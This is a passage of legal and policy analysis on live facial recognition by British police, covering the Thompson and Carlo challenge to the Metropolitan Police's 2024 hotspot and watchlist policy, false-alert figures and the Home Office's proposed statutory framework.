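The European Court of Human Rights stopped short of deciding the case on that basis and instead found the interference unnecessary. Dzehtsiarou (2024), in *Human rights limitations to face recognition technology*, highlights the court's statement that facial recognition measures need a high level of justification, and live facial recognition the highest. Russia's justification fell far short of that. Glukhin's protest was peaceful and had endangered nobody, so the court called the processing of his data "particularly intrusive" and held it incompatible with a democratic society governed by the rule of law.

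British courts must take *Glukhin v Russia* into account, but it does not directly contradict the passage in *Bridges*. Russian police used the cameras to look for Glukhin and arrest him, while the software in Cardiff discarded Bridges's facial data. The European judges therefore did not have to decide whether thousands of slight intrusions add up. But they did consider the chilling effect that identifying and arresting peaceful protesters could have on free expression and assembly. They gave this effect weight even though it falls partly on other people and the case was brought by one man about his own arrest.

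## How has the ruling shaped police policy, later litigation and legislation?

The Court of Appeal had objected only to the rules, so the police and the Home Office wrote more rules. The judges had suggested that the Home Secretary could amend the Surveillance Camera Code, and she did in 2021. Under the revised Code, chief officers should publish the categories of people they will put on watchlists and their criteria for deciding when and where to deploy. Each force still has to answer these "who" and "where" questions for itself. The College of Policing, the professional body for officers in England and Wales, added national guidance in 2022.

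William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, wrote in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) that practice still varied between forces in the recent deployments he had watched. Judges have examined the Metropolitan Police's policy more closely than any other since 2020, in *Thompson and Carlo*.

### The stop at London Bridge

The Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition in London since 2016 and made it fully operational in January 2020. On 23 February 2024 its cameras near London Bridge picked out Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software had matched him with his brother, who was wanted on a court warrant for breaching bail after being accused of seriously injuring Thompson.

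As Holgate and Farbey describe it, the officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned Thompson and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They stopped after checking police records on his brother, and a photograph of Thompson's passport on his phone confirmed who he was. Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that supported his case, says the stop lasted more than 20 minutes and that officers also checked him for scars and tattoos.

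Thompson sued in May 2024 with Silkie Carlo, the group's director, who had seen the stop. The Met had decided two months earlier to review its policy, and it published a new one on 11 September 2024. It paid Thompson a settlement, and the claimants dropped their challenge to the old policy and challenged the new one. So no court has ruled on the policy that applied when the police stopped him.

False alerts are rare as a share of the faces scanned. The Met recorded one for every 33,435 faces between January and early September 2024. In July 2024 it raised the similarity score needed for an alert from 0.6 to 0.64. It recorded no false alerts between the start of the new policy and the end of 2024, and 12 between January and 10 October 2025.

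A longer watchlist also gives the software more chances to be wrong. In tests for the Met at the old threshold, the National Physical Laboratory found one false match per 60,000 faces with a list of 1,000 people, and one per 6,000 with a list of 10,000. South Wales Police typically listed 400 to 800 people. The Met's lists averaged 15,537 in the eight months after September 2024, according to a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which intervened in the case.

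### The September 2024 policy

The Met may use live facial recognition only in one of three "use cases", each with its own rules on location and watchlists.

| Use case | Where | Who |
|---|---|---|
| A: hotspots | In a crime or missing person hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | For crime hotspots, the five categories described below; for missing person hotspots, every missing person the Met is looking for |
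| B: protective security | Within about 300 metres of critical infrastructure, or of a public event where intelligence points to a likely threat to public safety, or near the closest transport access points | Nine categories, including people convicted of terrorism offences, suspects whose alleged offences threaten public safety, and people under certain court orders |
| C: specific intelligence | Where a particular person who qualifies for a watchlist is likely to be | Suspects in serious crimes, people wanted by the courts, supervised offenders, missing or vulnerable people, and some victims of serious crime |

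The dispute was almost entirely about crime hotspots. The policy defines one as an area 300 to 500 metres across where crime, or the rate at which it is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Lindsey Chiswick, who is responsible for the technology at the Met, explained in a witness statement how the force identifies hotspots. The force lays a fixed grid of hexagons over London, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores every hexagon on the number of crimes over three years, how harmful they were, and how many days they occurred on. It then adjusts the score for crime in the neighbouring hexagons, so that moving the grid a few metres would make little difference.

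This is much more specific than anything South Wales Police had, and an outsider with the data could check the result. But because the ranking is relative, some hexagons in every command area must be in the top quarter, so a quiet area will have hotspots just as a violent one does.

Five groups may go on a crime hotspot watchlist:

- people whom the local command suspects of the main types of offence in that hotspot
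- people suspected of serious crime anywhere in the Met's area
- people wanted by the courts
- people under court orders connected with the hotspot's main types of offence
- offenders supervised under multi-agency public protection arrangements

An authorising officer must approve the main types of offence for each hotspot, choosing from 11 groups that include theft, drugs, immigration and terrorism offences. The policy has no category like South Wales's "other persons where intelligence is required". Big Brother Watch takes some credit for the narrower lists, saying that the Met removed broad categories for people at "risk of harm", "victims" and "associates". This slightly overstates the change, because the police can still list vulnerable people and victims of serious crime under use case C when they have specific intelligence about where those people are.

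### Why the court upheld it

Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim on 21 April 2026. Dan Squires, who had represented Bridges, argued that the policy left officers too much discretion over where to put the cameras. The judges replied that broad discretion is not unlawful in itself, and that the test is whether rules or principles prevent officers from using it arbitrarily.

Holgate and Farbey drew on two cases about stop and search. In *Gillan* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights condemned a terrorism power that let an officer stop people on a "hunch", without having to suspect anything. In *Roberts* (2015), the UK Supreme Court accepted a power aimed at knife crime because it required a reasonable belief supported by evidence, a defined area and a time limit. They thought the Met's facial recognition policy was very different from the power in *Gillan*, and "a long way from *Bridges*",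 because it set criteria for both watchlists and locations.

The claimants' evidence about geography therefore did not help their case. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated that hotspots and their access routes made up 85% of the Met's area, or 62% counting only roads and paths. Chiswick said that hotspots covered 25% of London and that officers could actually deploy in 7.6% of it. Utley's 62% is not directly comparable with Chiswick's 7.6%, because the first is a share of roads and paths and the second is a share of all London, including the river and back gardens. The judges did not have to choose between the estimates. They refused to admit Utley's reports because the share of a city that a policy covers does not determine whether the policy is lawful.

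Squires also said that the Met could pick almost any crowded place. Chiswick pointed out that the number of passers-by was not a criterion. The cameras had recorded about 97 faces a minute at a shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush and about nine a minute in Thornton Heath. Both places were hotspots, while Tate Modern and Tower Bridge were not.

#### "Operational experience"

The police may identify a hotspot from crime data, intelligence or "operational experience as to future criminality". Squires called the last opaque and subjective. The judges read it as the force's collective knowledge of policing London, and held that this experience had to show that crime in the area was in the top quarter. They did not think the Met had to list every judgement that might lead it to choose one place over another.

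This is partly convincing, because a stated threshold gives critics a standard for testing an officer's judgement, which the South Wales documents never did. But the policy joins the three sources with "and/or", so experience alone can be enough. And on the day the cameras go up, nobody can check a prediction about future crime.

#### The link between "who" and "where"

Squires's best argument was that nothing stopped the Met from looking in north-east London for a man who lived and offended in the south-west. Anya Proops, for the Met, accepted that three of the five categories (serious suspects, people wanted by the courts and supervised offenders) had no connection with the location. Holgate and Farbey answered that if the watchlist could locate somebody, adding other names made no difference to innocent passers-by. Haddon-Cave and Swift had said much the same in 2019 when considering proportionality.

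The judges did find a link for the other two categories, since the offences common in a hotspot help to determine who is on its list. The Met's records weaken this finding a little, because they show watchlists of identical size at different deployments. The judges agreed that the force may have used the same list in different places, in which case the location had little effect on the list. But they treated this as a complaint about how officers had applied the policy, which the claimants had not pleaded.

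The remaining safeguard was proportionality. Squires said that the policy merely restated the law and asked officers to follow it. South Wales Police had also required watchlists to be "proportionate and necessary", but the Court of Appeal still found its rules inadequate. The Met's guidance is more concrete. It names places that need special care, such as clinics, schools and places of worship, and warns that cameras may deter people from protesting. Officers must refuse a deployment if a less intrusive method would work. They must also treat a deployment as harder to justify the more people it affects, a factor to which the Court of Appeal declined to give weight in *Bridges*.

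#### Had the technology become more intrusive?

A more intrusive technology would have needed more precise rules, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission urged the court to reconsider how intrusive facial recognition was. Holgate and Farbey were not persuaded that "the technology or any other material factor" had changed significantly. They said the software still worked in the same way, without physical contact, and the police had no interest in the claimants' faces except by mistake.

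The Met now scans far more faces in total than South Wales Police did in *Bridges*, but its average deployment is only somewhat larger. South Wales Police may have scanned 500,000 faces over two years in about 50 deployments, or some 10,000 each. The Met scanned about 1.7 million in 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, or roughly 13,000 each, and Big Brother Watch puts the London figure for 2025 alone at 4.2 million. The Court of Appeal had treated the number of people scanned as a reason for stricter rules, yet Holgate and Farbey gave no separate weight to this growth.

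They also refused to consider the possible effects of permanent cameras, such as those in Croydon in south London, or of linking the software to CCTV, which they called speculation. That was a fair description of a citywide network, but the Croydon cameras were already in use when the court heard the case in January 2026.

### Can a force comply just by writing a fuller policy?

Thompson said he would seek to appeal, and Big Brother Watch began raising money for the appeal. There were no reports by early December 2026 that the Court of Appeal had given permission or heard the case.

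William Page, who teaches law at Birmingham, argued on the legal blog Inforrm that the judgment establishes much less than the Met's supporters suggest, because the court decided that the Met's use of the technology was foreseeable and did not consider whether it was necessary. He also criticised the claimants for not arguing proportionality or the public sector equality duty. The judges said that Squires had "no more than faintly asserted" a risk of racial discrimination. Page called this a missed opportunity, because the policy says only that officers "should consider" whether a deployment will affect some groups more than others. The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could fail the "in accordance with the law" test, but the evidence before them was that the National Physical Laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender.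 That finding does not settle whether the choice of locations is fair.

If the Met redefined a hotspot as anywhere in the top three-quarters for crime, the definition would be just as clear and easy to check, but far more people would walk past the cameras. Holgate and Farbey's reasoning gives little ground for objecting, because they said the choice between the top quarter and the top tenth had nothing to do with arbitrariness.

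Their reply, taken from the Supreme Court's judgment in *Gallagher* (2019), is that proportionality is the legal tool for deciding how much discretion is too much. Hannah Slarks made a similar point in *AI and Policing* on Panopticon, the blog of the barristers' chambers that supplied two of the Met's three counsel. She wrote that the Met had a big advantage over South Wales Police because it could read *Bridges* and see exactly what had troubled the court. In her view, detailed and careful policies are the easiest to defend.

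The reply is legally right, and it would be unfair to blame the judges for leaving out an argument that nobody made. Page is also right that the Met has not had to show in court that scanning millions of people is necessary. Anyone who tries to make the Met show this will have to address the Court of Appeal's remark that the effect on each passer-by is negligible, however many there are.

### The government's plans for a new law

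The Court of Appeal did not require an Act of Parliament, but ministers decided they wanted one. Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, announced a legal framework in July 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. A public consultation ran from 4 December 2025 to 12 February 2026. The Home Office told Parliament that the aim was to enable confident and consistent use "at significantly greater scale". A minister said in Westminster Brief's *Counterterrorism* that the government was meanwhile spending more than £11 million on 40 new live facial recognition units.

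The government had promised a response within 12 weeks of the consultation. It took nearly nine months. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) set out the main proposals:

- a specific law requiring police use of facial recognition to be "intelligence led and proportionate"
- an independent watchdog that could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force using the technology
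- a statutory code of practice for the police, and another for private businesses
- rigorous independent testing for bias by age, gender and race

The Home Office's formal consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), adds that the law will give users of such technology specific powers and obligations. The law will cover the police and other public bodies, and the watchdog will take over the functions of existing regulators.

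The testing requirement responds most directly to the 2020 judgment, which found that South Wales Police had never properly checked its software for bias. The watchdog would also fill a practical gap, because people the police have scanned or stopped now usually have to bring a case themselves. However, the announcement does not mention independent approval before each deployment.

On the "where" question, the Home Office says police will use the technology only when officers believe wanted people "could be present in an area". The Court of Appeal's example was stricter, a policy requiring reasonable grounds for thinking that people on the watchlist *would* be there. With 15,000 names on a list, a test of possibility would rule out very few places. The Met's deployments each identify about nine listed people on average, judging by the Equality and Human Rights Commission's figures. If Parliament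 adopted the looser wording, the Act might restrict the Met less than its present hotspot rules do. On the "who" question, the announcement refers only to "wanted people", and the detailed categories may not appear until the code is published.

Police figures have welcomed both the judgment and the plans. Sir Mark Rowley, the Met's Commissioner, called the ruling significant in Police Professional's *MPS wins judicial review over use of LFR* (2026). Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, compared the technology with fingerprints and DNA and said that the consultation had been "absolutely necessary" to win public acceptance. The Home Office argues largely from results, crediting the fixed cameras in Croydon with 173 arrests between October 2025 and March 2026, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. The Met also reported a 10.5% fall in crime in the area compared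 with the previous year. The arrests are the better evidence, because a fall in one district over one year could have many causes.

Civil liberties groups have long asked for legislation, but they want it to be stricter than the law ministers have described, which would allow any proportionate use. Liberty welcomed the commitment to legislate in May 2026 but said that safeguards should have come before the cameras. Big Brother Watch wants the police to use live facial recognition only in the most serious cases, and is alarmed that the government is expanding the technology while drafting the rules.

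Webster supports the government's direction but still wants to know what the tests of necessity and proportionality will look like, and which safeguards will be in the Act and which in the code. The King's Speech in May 2026 promised the framework as part of a Police Reform Bill, which the government had not yet laid before Parliament when Webster published his statement on 17 November.
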